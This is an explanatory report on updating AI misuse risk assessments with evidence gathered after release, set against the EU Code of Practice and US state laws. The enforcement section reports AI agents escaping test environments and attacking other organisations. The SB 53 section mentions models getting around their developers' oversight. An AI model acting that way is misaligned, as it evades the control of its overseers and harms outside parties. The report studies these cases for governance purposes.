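# Updating AI Risk Assessments with Evidence of Misuse After Deployment

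## Risk assessments, threat models and evidence of misuse

For developers of the most capable AI models, a risk assessment is a documented judgement of how likely and how severe the harms from a model are, and whether those harms are acceptable. Part of it covers misuse, which is the deliberate use of the model to break into computers, run frauds, build weapons or do other damage. The developer makes this judgement before releasing the model to the public. After release, the company's investigators find accounts that are running attacks, victims report crimes, and security firms publish what they have seen. These observations are misuse evidence, and collecting them is part of what the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls post-market monitoring. Some of them contradict what the developer assumed when it decided to release the model. Updating the risk assessment means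 revising the earlier judgement where it no longer holds.

### What an assessment contains

Most large developers work from a framework, a standing document on how they assess and limit severe risks from all their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve describe safeguards for released models. Nine also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger protection.

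A developer produces a risk assessment by applying the method in its framework to particular models. Anthropic, for example, publishes both. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must set out the threat models, which describe who could misuse a model, by what steps and to what harm. It must also give the results of capability tests, the safeguards and how well they work, and the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. Finally, it must state whether the company believes that the benefits justify the remaining risk, and why. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. Anthropic published the first one in February 2026 and limited it to a small number of catastrophic risks.

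*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example of how these pieces could combine into one argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. The one in the paper concerns a hypothetical assistant that could help with serious harm if it answered every request, so the argument depends on the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to harm. A red team, which the developer pays to attack its own defences, tries to get the assistant to answer these requests, and the developer records how long this takes.

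The developer then feeds those times into a model of uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, due to the AI model. One curve relates the time a novice puts into an attack to its chance of success, and a second describes how much time novices are willing to spend. Safeguards shift the first curve because getting around a filter takes time that could have gone into the attack. The developer combines the curves to estimate the risk with the assistant on the market, then subtracts the risk without it to get the risk the assistant adds. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimate stays below a limit it chose beforehand.

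### What tests before release leave open

Red-teamers can find out how long it takes to defeat a filter, but not how many strangers will bother to try.

The gap is easiest to see when the risk is written as a product. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the risk from each type of cyberattack into four parameters, quantities in a threat model that an analyst can estimate. In simplified form:

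expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They built nine such models. For each, they first used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate the risk with little or no AI. They then asked how the parameters would change for an AI model with a given score on Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks of cybersecurity skill. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method, which uses Monte Carlo simulation to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the total. The analyst repeatedly draws random values for every parameter and collects the results.

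A benchmark score bears most directly on the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds. For the other parameters, it gives experts little more than a starting point for their own judgement. The number of people who try, for example, depends on what they stand to gain, what other tools they have and how much they fear being caught, and a laboratory test cannot reproduce any of these.

The skill of the people who misuse a model is also an assumption. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and their argument depends on the red team being more competent on average than the novices who actually attempt misuse. It also depends on the claim that the assistant adds risk only by helping novices along the one route under study. The third unknown is the choice of targets, since the same break-in does far more harm at a hospital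 chain than at a small shop, and a more capable model may let attackers break into better-defended targets.

Experts can fill these gaps, but they don't agree much. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists to estimate the parameters of one of their scenarios in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The estimates varied far more for the quantities (actors, attempts, harm) than for the probabilities, partly because a probability has to lie between zero and one, while the number of criminals has no such upper limit. Even so, the specialists differed most on the parameters for which tests provide the least evidence. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

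Tests can also fail to establish what a model can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. They add that important gaps remain in the evidence on how safeguards perform in real use, partly because models change too quickly for anyone to collect systematic data. A release decision therefore relies on assumptions that the developer could not check at the time, and evidence of misuse is often the first chance to check them.

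### From a finding to a revised estimate

Developers may divide the work differently, but an update has to get through six steps:

1. Record the finding: what happened, when, with which model, and how the developer came to know of it.
2. Screen it: judge whether it is credible, whether it is new, and whether the AI model made a difference.
3. Match it to the assumption or parameter on which it bears.
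4. Re-estimate that parameter, and the total risk that depends on it.
5. Decide whether the risk is still acceptable.
6. Document the change, the reasons for it and who made the decision.

Much of what a company does after discovering misuse is not on this list. Banning the account, warning the victims and calling the police are incident response. Retraining a filter to block the same trick repairs a safeguard. Changing the thresholds or procedures that apply to all models revises the framework, which Anthropic has done often, issuing nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. A company can do all of this without changing its estimate of the risk.

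A case from 2026 shows the difference between fixing a safeguard and reassessing the risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Closing the gap fixed the safeguard but did not establish how large the risk had been in the meantime. According to an independent blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also went back and changed its rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons for the worse. A fault in the company's own systems prompted this change, not a case of misuse, but it is still an example of new information altering an earlier risk assessment.

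### An invented example: extortion by one person

The following example and its figures are invented. A developer has a threat model for AI-assisted extortion, in which criminals use the developer's AI model to break into a company's network, copy customer files and demand money for not publishing them. Before release, the developer expected two attempts a year (the product of actors and attempts per actor, the first two parameters in the formula above). It gave each attempt a 10% chance of success and estimated that each success would cause $1 million of harm. The expected harm was 2 × 0.10 × $1 million, or $0.2 million a year. These figures summarise the developer's prior, which is its view of the parameters before any new data. A full prior would be a probability distribution for each parameter.

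The figure of two attempts rests on a qualitative assumption that extortion of this kind takes a skilled team and that few such teams exist. Some months after release, a report describes one person with no hacking background who carried out the entire extortion with only the model's help.

The investigator first records the model version, the dates, the victim, what the user asked the model to do and how the case was discovered. The investigator also records what is unknown, such as whether the victim paid or how many other companies the user targeted first.

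Screening a report of misuse should include checking whether the description of the person as "unskilled" is inferred from clumsy prompts or has firmer support. It should also include checking whether the person could have managed with a tool that anyone can download, because the case would then be evidence about crime in general but little evidence about uplift. The definition of a misuse attempt can also exclude relevant cases. Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. That is sensible for the large-scale harms they have in mind, but a developer who applied the same rule to extortion would never count a criminal who needed four days.

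The third step is the easiest to get wrong. The report contradicts the assumption that the crime takes a skilled team, which had kept the expected number of attempts as low as two. One sound case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. The likely mistake is to revise the success rate as well, because the attack worked. One success is weak evidence about the rate when nobody has counted the failures, and the cases that reach a developer are not a representative sample of those that happen.

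The estimated number of attempts therefore has to go up. Bayes' rule can determine by how much, but the developer first has to decide whether to model the unskilled individuals separately from the skilled teams. Unskilled individuals probably fail more often, and they may go after smaller victims. Raising the estimate of two attempts while keeping the 10% success rate and $1 million harm would treat them as if they were skilled teams. It is cleaner to add a second group to the threat model, with its own number of attempts, success rate and harm. The total estimated harm can then only rise, provided that nothing about the skilled teams has changed.

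The developer next compares the new total with the level of risk it had accepted. This works only if it recorded that level in comparable terms, and many published ratings use words instead of numbers. The Next Web notes that in the August 2026 report, Anthropic moved its estimate of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Such labels are so coarse that a risk could grow several times over without changing its label. The developer in the example might add safeguards, restrict access, or conclude that the benefits still justify the larger figure. Leaving the model unchanged can be a legitimate result, as long as someone compared the two numbers.

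The last step is to record the old and new estimates, the evidence, the date, and who made the decision. This record matters because the next model's assessment will probably borrow heavily from this one, and an outdated claim such as "requires a skilled team" will be carried over unless someone has removed it.

### Real counterparts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a real report like the invented one. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and one of its headings reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases include a political hacker with stolen access keys and several financially motivated individuals. Each sustained a campaign against many victims that the investigators judged would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

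Anthropic also reports an extortion case in which suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it, took more than a terabyte from a technology provider and staged it on a public website to press for a ransom. Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and novel and describes them as untypical, so they are good evidence of what an attacker needs but poor evidence of how many attackers there are.

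Anthropic describes both response and repair in each case. It writes that it disrupted the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

A formal update would be difficult at the matching step. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four thresholds: non-novel chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. It does not list cyberattacks, although METR found cyber operations among the threat models of an earlier version and cybersecurity in the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The blog commentary on the August 2026 Risk Report notes that the report has no chapter or rating for offensive cyber, even though the commentary describes it as the largest driver of change in the document. The four categories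 are a minimum and Anthropic can add to them, but until it adds one for cyberattacks, a finding about extortion has no formal rating of its own to revise.

### The 2026 workshop on risk modelling

How well anyone could carry out steps three and four is an open research question. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) based *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and governance, literature reviews, and their own later analysis. The paper is meant to give researchers a structured list of open questions, and to give practitioners and policymakers enough background to engage with those questions. It covers catastrophic misuse in cyber and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, plus some cases of loss of control.

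The workshop paper also compares two existing proposals. One is the scenario method of Murray and colleagues, and the other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them, to judge whether a cyber threat has crossed a risk threshold. Contributors to the workshop paper had developed both proposals, so the comparison is not independent. The paper does not try to answer the questions on its list, build a complete model of any one risk, or judge any developer.

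The participants called validation and updating "among the most technically underdeveloped aspects of the field". The usual way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers can check a flood model against flood records. But the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models. Near misses might serve as a substitute, but they are badly documented. Jackson and colleagues add that much of the institutional infrastructure for validation and updating does not exist yet either. These conclusions are the considered opinion of a small group, some of whom build such models professionally, rather than a measurement, but the reasons for them do not depend on the group's authority.

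Some of the difficulties come from how the models are built. Most of them describe one likely attack against one assumed defence at a single point in time, while attackers and defenders both keep adapting. Most also treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. In the extortion case, for example, new evidence about the skill an attacker needs also bears on the number of attempts, the success rate and the choice of victims. Modelling these links explicitly takes much more work as parameters are added, since five parameters make ten pairs and ten make forty-five.

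Uplift also becomes harder to measure as criminals work AI into their ordinary operations, because measuring it requires knowing what they would have achieved without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect that controlled trials with recruited participants may eventually be the only way to make this comparison.

The participants suggested partial remedies. Analysts can vary each input to see which ones affect the total most, and focus on those. They can also test one link of a threat model at a time, for instance by measuring how much better novice hackers do with an AI model than without one.

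The most tractable proposal was to keep a register of every assumption behind every parameter, with the evidence for it and the confidence placed in it, and to monitor threat intelligence, incident databases and usage logs for anything that undermines an entry. In the extortion example, the register would have listed the assumption that the crime takes a skilled team, and the new report would have directly undermined it. Jackson and colleagues concede that whether such a register would work in practice depends on who can see the logs and incident reports, and on who has the mandate and resources to act on them.

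## Reassessment duties in the EU Code of Practice

In the European Union, a developer can promise the authorities to follow a reassessment procedure much like the six steps above by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which has a chapter on safety and security. The chairs and vice-chairs of three expert working groups put their names to this chapter in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments and divides each into numbered measures.

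The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable general-purpose models, whose harms could spread across the EU market. A signatory has to assess at least four risks for each such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence, which Anthropic's list of four thresholds omits, includes making it much easier for malicious people to start attacking. In the invented example, the developer would therefore have a risk estimate to revise after the one-person extortion, although it might argue that a single extortion is weak evidence about "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", the Code's phrase for this risk.

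### Legal status

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. The binding duties come from the EU's AI Act, mainly Article 55, which covers developers of models with systemic risk. These duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. A developer may show that it complies by appropriate means other than the Code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

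The chapter's objectives state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of complying with the Act, so signing it doesn't guarantee compliance. By the same logic, a signatory that updates a report late has not automatically broken the law, but it has weakened the evidence it meant to use to show compliance.

The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office can demand documents under Article 91 and test a model under Article 92. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, including for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer.

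### From monitoring to a new estimate

Suppose the developer in the extortion example has signed the Code, and its investigators have just found the lone extortionist. The finding enters the procedure through Measure 3.5, on post-market monitoring, which requires signatories to gather information about the model's capabilities, tendencies, effects and affordances (roughly, what its tools and settings allow it to do). The monitoring must help the signatory determine whether the risk could have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The Model Report is the document in which the signatory explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable.

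Measure 3.5 lists eleven example monitoring methods. The one most relevant to misuse is collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and any resulting incidents. Signatories can also monitor software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use, or log inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. Other methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for people who find faults. Signatories must take the listed methods into account but do not have to use them. A developer could therefore comply without collecting information about breaches, provided that its monitoring as a whole was "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose.

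The measure has firmer requirements for outside evaluation. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed, the signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. But these evaluators, like the developer's own red team, can't find out how many people try to misuse the model.

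The signatory then uses the finding in risk identification under Measure 2.1. It lists the risks that could come from the model, taking into account its monitoring results, serious incidents and near misses. It also considers evidence about "similar models", which include other companies' models with roughly the same capabilities, so a rival's published report of an extortion campaign counts. For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios, which serve as threat models. Here it would add a scenario in which one unskilled person carries out the whole crime.

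Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution, a range of percentages multiplied by a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". The Code therefore allows labels as coarse as those in Anthropic's Risk Report, and a developer can keep the same label after the extortion case and still comply.

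The Code requires "state-of-the-art" estimation methods but has no rule for how much a new observation should change an estimate. Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. Since Jackson and colleagues found that updating is among the least developed parts of the field, this standard currently gives developers little guidance.

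Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess risk continuously. Between releases, a signatory runs lighter tests at trigger points it has defined in advance, based for example on elapsed time, the computing power used in training or a change in who has access. It combines the results with its monitoring and with information about serious incidents. It then either widens or deepens its assessment, or repeats the whole process. If it only widens or deepens the assessment, it doesn't have to send the AI Office a new report, but it must keep track of its key decisions and show them on request. The choice is largely the signatory's own until the evidence meets the test in Measure 7.6.

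### The test for updating a Model Report

Measure 7.6 requires an update when the signatory has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The glossary defines neither phrase.

On an ordinary reading, "reasonable grounds" require less than proof. They also don't depend on what the developer's staff conclude, so a developer with strong evidence could not avoid the duty by declining to draw the obvious inference. But the developer must already have the evidence. A company that monitors little will seldom have such grounds, so the duty to monitor, though vague, is more important than it looks. The word "materially" favours the developer, because evidence that only slightly weakens the justification is not enough.

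The test also applies to the justification, and only indirectly to the risk, so how much a misuse case matters depends on the argument the developer made before release. If the Model Report argued that few people would attempt extortion because the crime takes a skilled team, one sound counterexample refutes that premise, and an update is due even if the revised total risk stays below the accepted limit. If the report argued instead that the model scored below a threshold on cyber benchmarks, the same case does not formally contradict the argument. The developer would have to reason backwards from the case and ask whether the benchmarks had missed something.

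Measure 4.1 makes the second kind of argument easy to write. For each of the four named risks, the signatory must define risk tiers in terms of what the model can do, and may also include risk estimates in them. The measure also requires a safety margin that allows for errors in the assessment and for safeguards that fail. A wide margin is prudent, but it also means that more unfavourable evidence can accumulate before the justification counts as undermined. The margin must take into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a developer whose past estimates proved too low should set a wider margin next time.

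Samwald and colleagues give five examples of grounds for an update:

1. One of the conditions that the signatory named in advance has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training or new tools.
3. People's use of the model, or its integration into other systems, has changed or will change materially.
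4. Serious incidents or near misses have occurred with this model or a similar one.
5. New developments cast serious doubt on whether test results hold outside the laboratory, materially improve testing methods, or suggest for other reasons that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

All of these examples except the second can occur without any change to the model. The extortion case fits the fifth because it contradicts an assumption in the assessment. It also fits the fourth if the harm was serious, and the third if it is part of a wider change in who uses the model. Read literally, the fourth example would oblige every developer of similar models to reassess after a near miss with any one of them. Measure 1.3, on updating frameworks, is narrower and covers incidents and near misses that are "likely to indicate" that a risk is unacceptable. Measure 7.6 lacks this qualification, so it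 is sensible to apply the general test to each example, and borderline cases remain a matter of judgement.

### Conditions that a developer sets in advance

The first example depends on Measure 7.2(2), which requires the Model Report to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is one of the more useful provisions in the chapter because the developer writes the conditions before it knows what evidence will arrive, and before it has customers and revenue to lose by admitting that the evidence matters. Measure 7.3 also requires the developer to explain uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. A developer that took both measures seriously would have much of the assumption register that Jackson and colleagues proposed.

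A good condition for the extortion threat model might read: "The justification fails if one person with no hacking background completes an extortion using the model, or if we confirm more than five attempts in a year." An investigator could check each half against a case file. A condition such as "the threat landscape changes materially" would add almost nothing, because somebody would still have to make the judgement the general test already requires.

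The Code permits both. It requires risk tiers to be measurable but doesn't require the same of the conditions, and a developer has some incentive to choose conditions it doesn't expect to occur. The AI Office can object, since it receives the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires. Outsiders mostly can't, because Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

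### What the full reassessment involves

Under Measure 1.2, the signatory has to carry out the full assessment again whenever the conditions for updating the Model Report apply. The signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process from the start. It can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so the developer in the example could keep its analysis of biological weapons and redo the one for cyber offence.

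New tests are probably the slowest part of a reassessment. An appendix to the Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. It also generally requires independent external evaluators in addition to the developer's own team. A reassessment that needs new tests would take a month or more, while one that only revises the estimated number of attackers could be much quicker.

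If the risk turns out to be unacceptable, or looks likely to become so soon, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to act before proceeding. The developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, strengthen its safeguards and reassess the risks. Measure 8.1 requires the developer to have decided beforehand who is responsible for managing these risks. The updated report needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why it changed. These requirements match the documentation step at the end of the six-step procedure.

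### The deadlines

The Code has two sets of clocks, one for assessments and another for incidents.

| Duty | The clock starts when | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Update the Model Report because of new evidence | the developer becomes aware of the grounds | "a reasonable amount of time" |
| Update the Model Report because of a deliberate change to the model | the change makes an update necessary | before the changed model goes on the market |
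| Give the AI Office the updated report | the company approves the update | 5 business days |
| Scheduled update for a developer's most capable models | the AI Office receives the last report | 6 months |
| Assess the framework | the model goes on the market | 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds |
| First report: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | the developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days |
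| First report: serious cybersecurity breach | same | 5 days |
| First report: death of a person | same | 10 days |
| First report: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | same | 15 days |
| Progress reports on an unresolved incident | the first report goes in | at least every 4 weeks |
| Final report | the developer resolves the incident | 60 days |

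The Code sets a fixed deadline for reporting an incident but none for reassessing the risk because of it. If the developer in the example learned of the extortion on 1 March and the break-in counted as a serious breach, its first report would be due by 6 March and the next by 3 April. Neither the developer nor the AI Office could use the Code to determine when the new risk assessment was late.

The five-business-day deadline for sharing the update doesn't solve this, because it runs only from when the signatory approves the update, so a slow internal sign-off delays it. The signatory may also take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the signatory promptly sends an interim report with its justification and any material changes to the risk landscape.

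There are reasons to leave the date open, because a reassessment needs more analysis than a first incident report. The incident report contains facts the developer already has, and the Code lets the developer note what it doesn't yet know. The analysis needed for a reassessment varies widely between a single fraud and a new route to a biological weapon, and a short deadline might produce a hasty document that defends the old conclusion. As a reasonable compromise, the Code could have required an interim report within, for example, 30 days of the evidence, stating whether the old justification still stood, with the full analysis to follow.

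The framework assessment is a weak substitute for a missing deadline, because a signatory can pass it without producing a new risk estimate for any particular model. The signatory only has to check whether its procedures suit the risks and whether it has followed them. Measure 1.3 requires this assessment every 12 months, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the framework or the signatory's adherence to it has been or will be materially undermined.

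### What the incident reports contain

Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look for serious incidents beyond their own logs, in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also have to tell users and companies that build on the model how to report one. Measure 9.2 then works as a reporting template with nine entries:

1. the start and end dates;
2. the harm and the victims;
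3. the chain of events;
4. the model involved;
5. the material that shows how the model was involved;
6. what the signatory has done or intends to do in response;
7. what it recommends the authorities do;
8. an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs people used and any safeguard that failed;
9. related patterns from post-market monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The first report covers the first seven entries, and the final report covers all nine. Measure 9.4 requires the signatory to keep the documentation for at least five years.

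No entry requires the revised risk estimate. A signatory could include it under its response to the incident, but it could also report only that it banned an account and repaired a filter. Measure 9.2 does require signatories to investigate causes and effects "with a view to informing systemic risk assessment". The glossary also counts an incident as resolved only once the signatory has adopted measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. A developer that never reassessed the risk should therefore be unable to treat the incident as resolved. But the Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, so it could remain unresolved for a long time, with a progress report every four weeks.

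The AI Office is less likely to learn of near misses. A near miss can be a ground for updating the Model Report, but signatories have no duty to report one by itself. Under this measure, the AI Office receives data on near misses only when the data seems connected to a serious incident. If a developer foils a major extortion attempt and decides that its justification still holds, the AI Office may never learn that the developer faced that decision.

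### Three exemptions from the six-monthly update

The scheduled update could make up for the missing deadline. Every six months, a signatory has to repeat the full assessment for each of its most capable models on the market and give the AI Office a new report. The repeat assessment would catch misuse evidence that nobody had thought serious enough to act on when it arrived. However, Measure 7.6 allows three exemptions, and each affects misuse evidence differently.

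**Unchanged capabilities.** A signatory can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report. This is reasonable for laboratory tests, since repeating them on the same model would mostly produce the same scores and take staff away from new tests. It is much less reasonable for misuse, because all four parameters in the formula from the previous section can change while the model stays the same, as criminals share techniques, more of them try, they try more often and they target richer victims.

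The AI Office might argue that the arrival of more criminals changes a model's affordances, so the exemption no longer applies. An appendix lists "the potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" under the heading "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources", without separating the affordances from the other sources. Criminals more naturally belong among the other sources, which would leave the exemption in place. But the Code calls for interpretation in line with its purpose of assessing and reducing risk, so the narrower view of the exemption is at least arguable.

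Whichever reading prevails, the signatory must still monitor the model and update the report if evidence materially undermines the justification. The exemption removes only the fixed date. But most new information about an unchanged model comes from field evidence, and the exemption leaves the signatory with no deadline for considering it. A scheduled review limited to usage data and incidents would take far less work than a new round of tests and would solve most of this problem.

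The second exemption applies if the developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month. For example, a developer that released a model in January, with a scheduled update due in July, can skip the update if it plans to release a stronger model in late July. Once the stronger model is out, the January model may no longer count among the developer's most capable models, in which case the six-monthly duty no longer applies to it. A developer that releases a stronger model every six months might never have to do a scheduled update for any of them.

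The new model still needs a full assessment before release, and Measure 2.1 requires the developer to consider what it has learned about similar models, which would normally include the predecessor. The extortion case should therefore appear in the new model's report. But there may be no fresh decision about the old model, which can stay on the market with the same users and weaknesses. Measure 7.6 also has no rule for cases where the developer skips the update and the new model's launch is then delayed.

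The third exemption covers a new model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model" on every systemic risk the signatory has identified. The signatory must not foresee any materially different risk scenarios, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no other known reason to think the new model is materially riskier. The reference model must either have completed the full assessment, with its report received by the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published, in which case it may never have gone through the Code's procedure.

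Evidence of misuse can end this exemption. A model cannot serve as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable, so a serious finding about one model can affect every model that relies on comparison with it. The signatory then has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. However, signatories are also exempt from giving outside evaluators free access to similarly safe models, so fewer people can produce such a finding.

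### Enforcement since August 2026

On 17 July 2026, shortly before its powers began, the AI Office raised the use of field data at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where it discusses the Code with the companies that have signed it. According to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, officials explained how analysing the use of released models can support post-market monitoring and contribute to systemic risk assessments, and described this information as a complement to pre-release tests. The presentation supports a reading of the Code in which usage data belongs in the risk assessment itself, but CADE Project mentions no new threshold or deadline.

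The same meeting covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which some developers might use to justify changing their approach to safety when competitors release potentially unsafe models. The AI Office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Under Measure 7.6, a report that criminals are exploiting a rival's model is a warning about similar models. The danger for reassessment is that a developer with a marginal-risk clause might also cite the report to argue that its own model adds little to the existing risk.

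The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers before the authorities, so his date may come from the letters. One set of questions covered safety, security, external testing and monitoring after release. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. He also reports that the AI Office opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on these models. The AI Office could use these channels to learn of misuse that a developer has missed or not disclosed.

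The Commission's tone hardened in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the press was describing the incidents as the first test of enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies, and noted that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to the incidents.

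These incidents involved the developers' own agents during testing, so they are not misuse in the sense of outsiders using a released model to do harm. The reporting system was still used for them. The Code's duty to report serious incidents covers a model's entire life, including development, while post-market monitoring begins only when the model goes on the market.

In Lisbon in November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists that companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that officials had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The companies had answered the August requests for information,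 and the AI Office was still analysing the replies. She said that such requests were the usual first step and that investigations could follow, which suggests that the "investigation" reported in October was not yet a formal one.

On 6 November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news outlet Rapporteur, reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the questions also covered how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices in response. The nine-entry incident report has no separate entry for these changes, so the AI Office had to ask about them separately, months after the first incidents.

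The answers will be hard to check. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urge EU leaders to enforce the Code in full, with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Under Measure 7.6, for example, the developer collects most of the evidence, judges whether it undermines the developer's own justification, and decides when the update is finished. To challenge that judgement, the AI Office would need to see the misuse evidence as well as the report. Its power to demand documents under Article 91 is probably the most direct way to get that evidence.

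## Review and reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models. These laws are mandatory, whereas developers can choose whether to sign the EU Code. None of the three laws directly requires a developer to reassess a released model when evidence of misuse contradicts the original risk assessment. All three require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer has a duty to reassess only if its framework includes one.

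The laws share most of their wording. They cover "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

### What California's SB 53 requires

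The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. One of the ten is "revisiting and updating the frontier AI framework, including any criteria that trigger updates".

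The word "any" means a developer need not have such criteria. The criteria concern the framework, not the risk assessment of a particular model. A developer could comply without mentioning misuse, for example by stating that it will revise the framework whenever a new international standard appears. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review can end without a change. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

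A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to correct this report later. The developer has considerable influence over what counts as "substantially modified", since its framework must explain how it decides this.

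Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. Internal use is the developer's own use of its models, for instance to write software or run experiments, and the risks include a model getting around the company's oversight. Unlike the Code's six-monthly update, these summaries need not cover misuse by customers. A developer could therefore file four accurate summaries in a year when customers increasingly used its models for extortion, and never mention it. Developers also only have to summarise the assessments they make, not make a new one each quarter.

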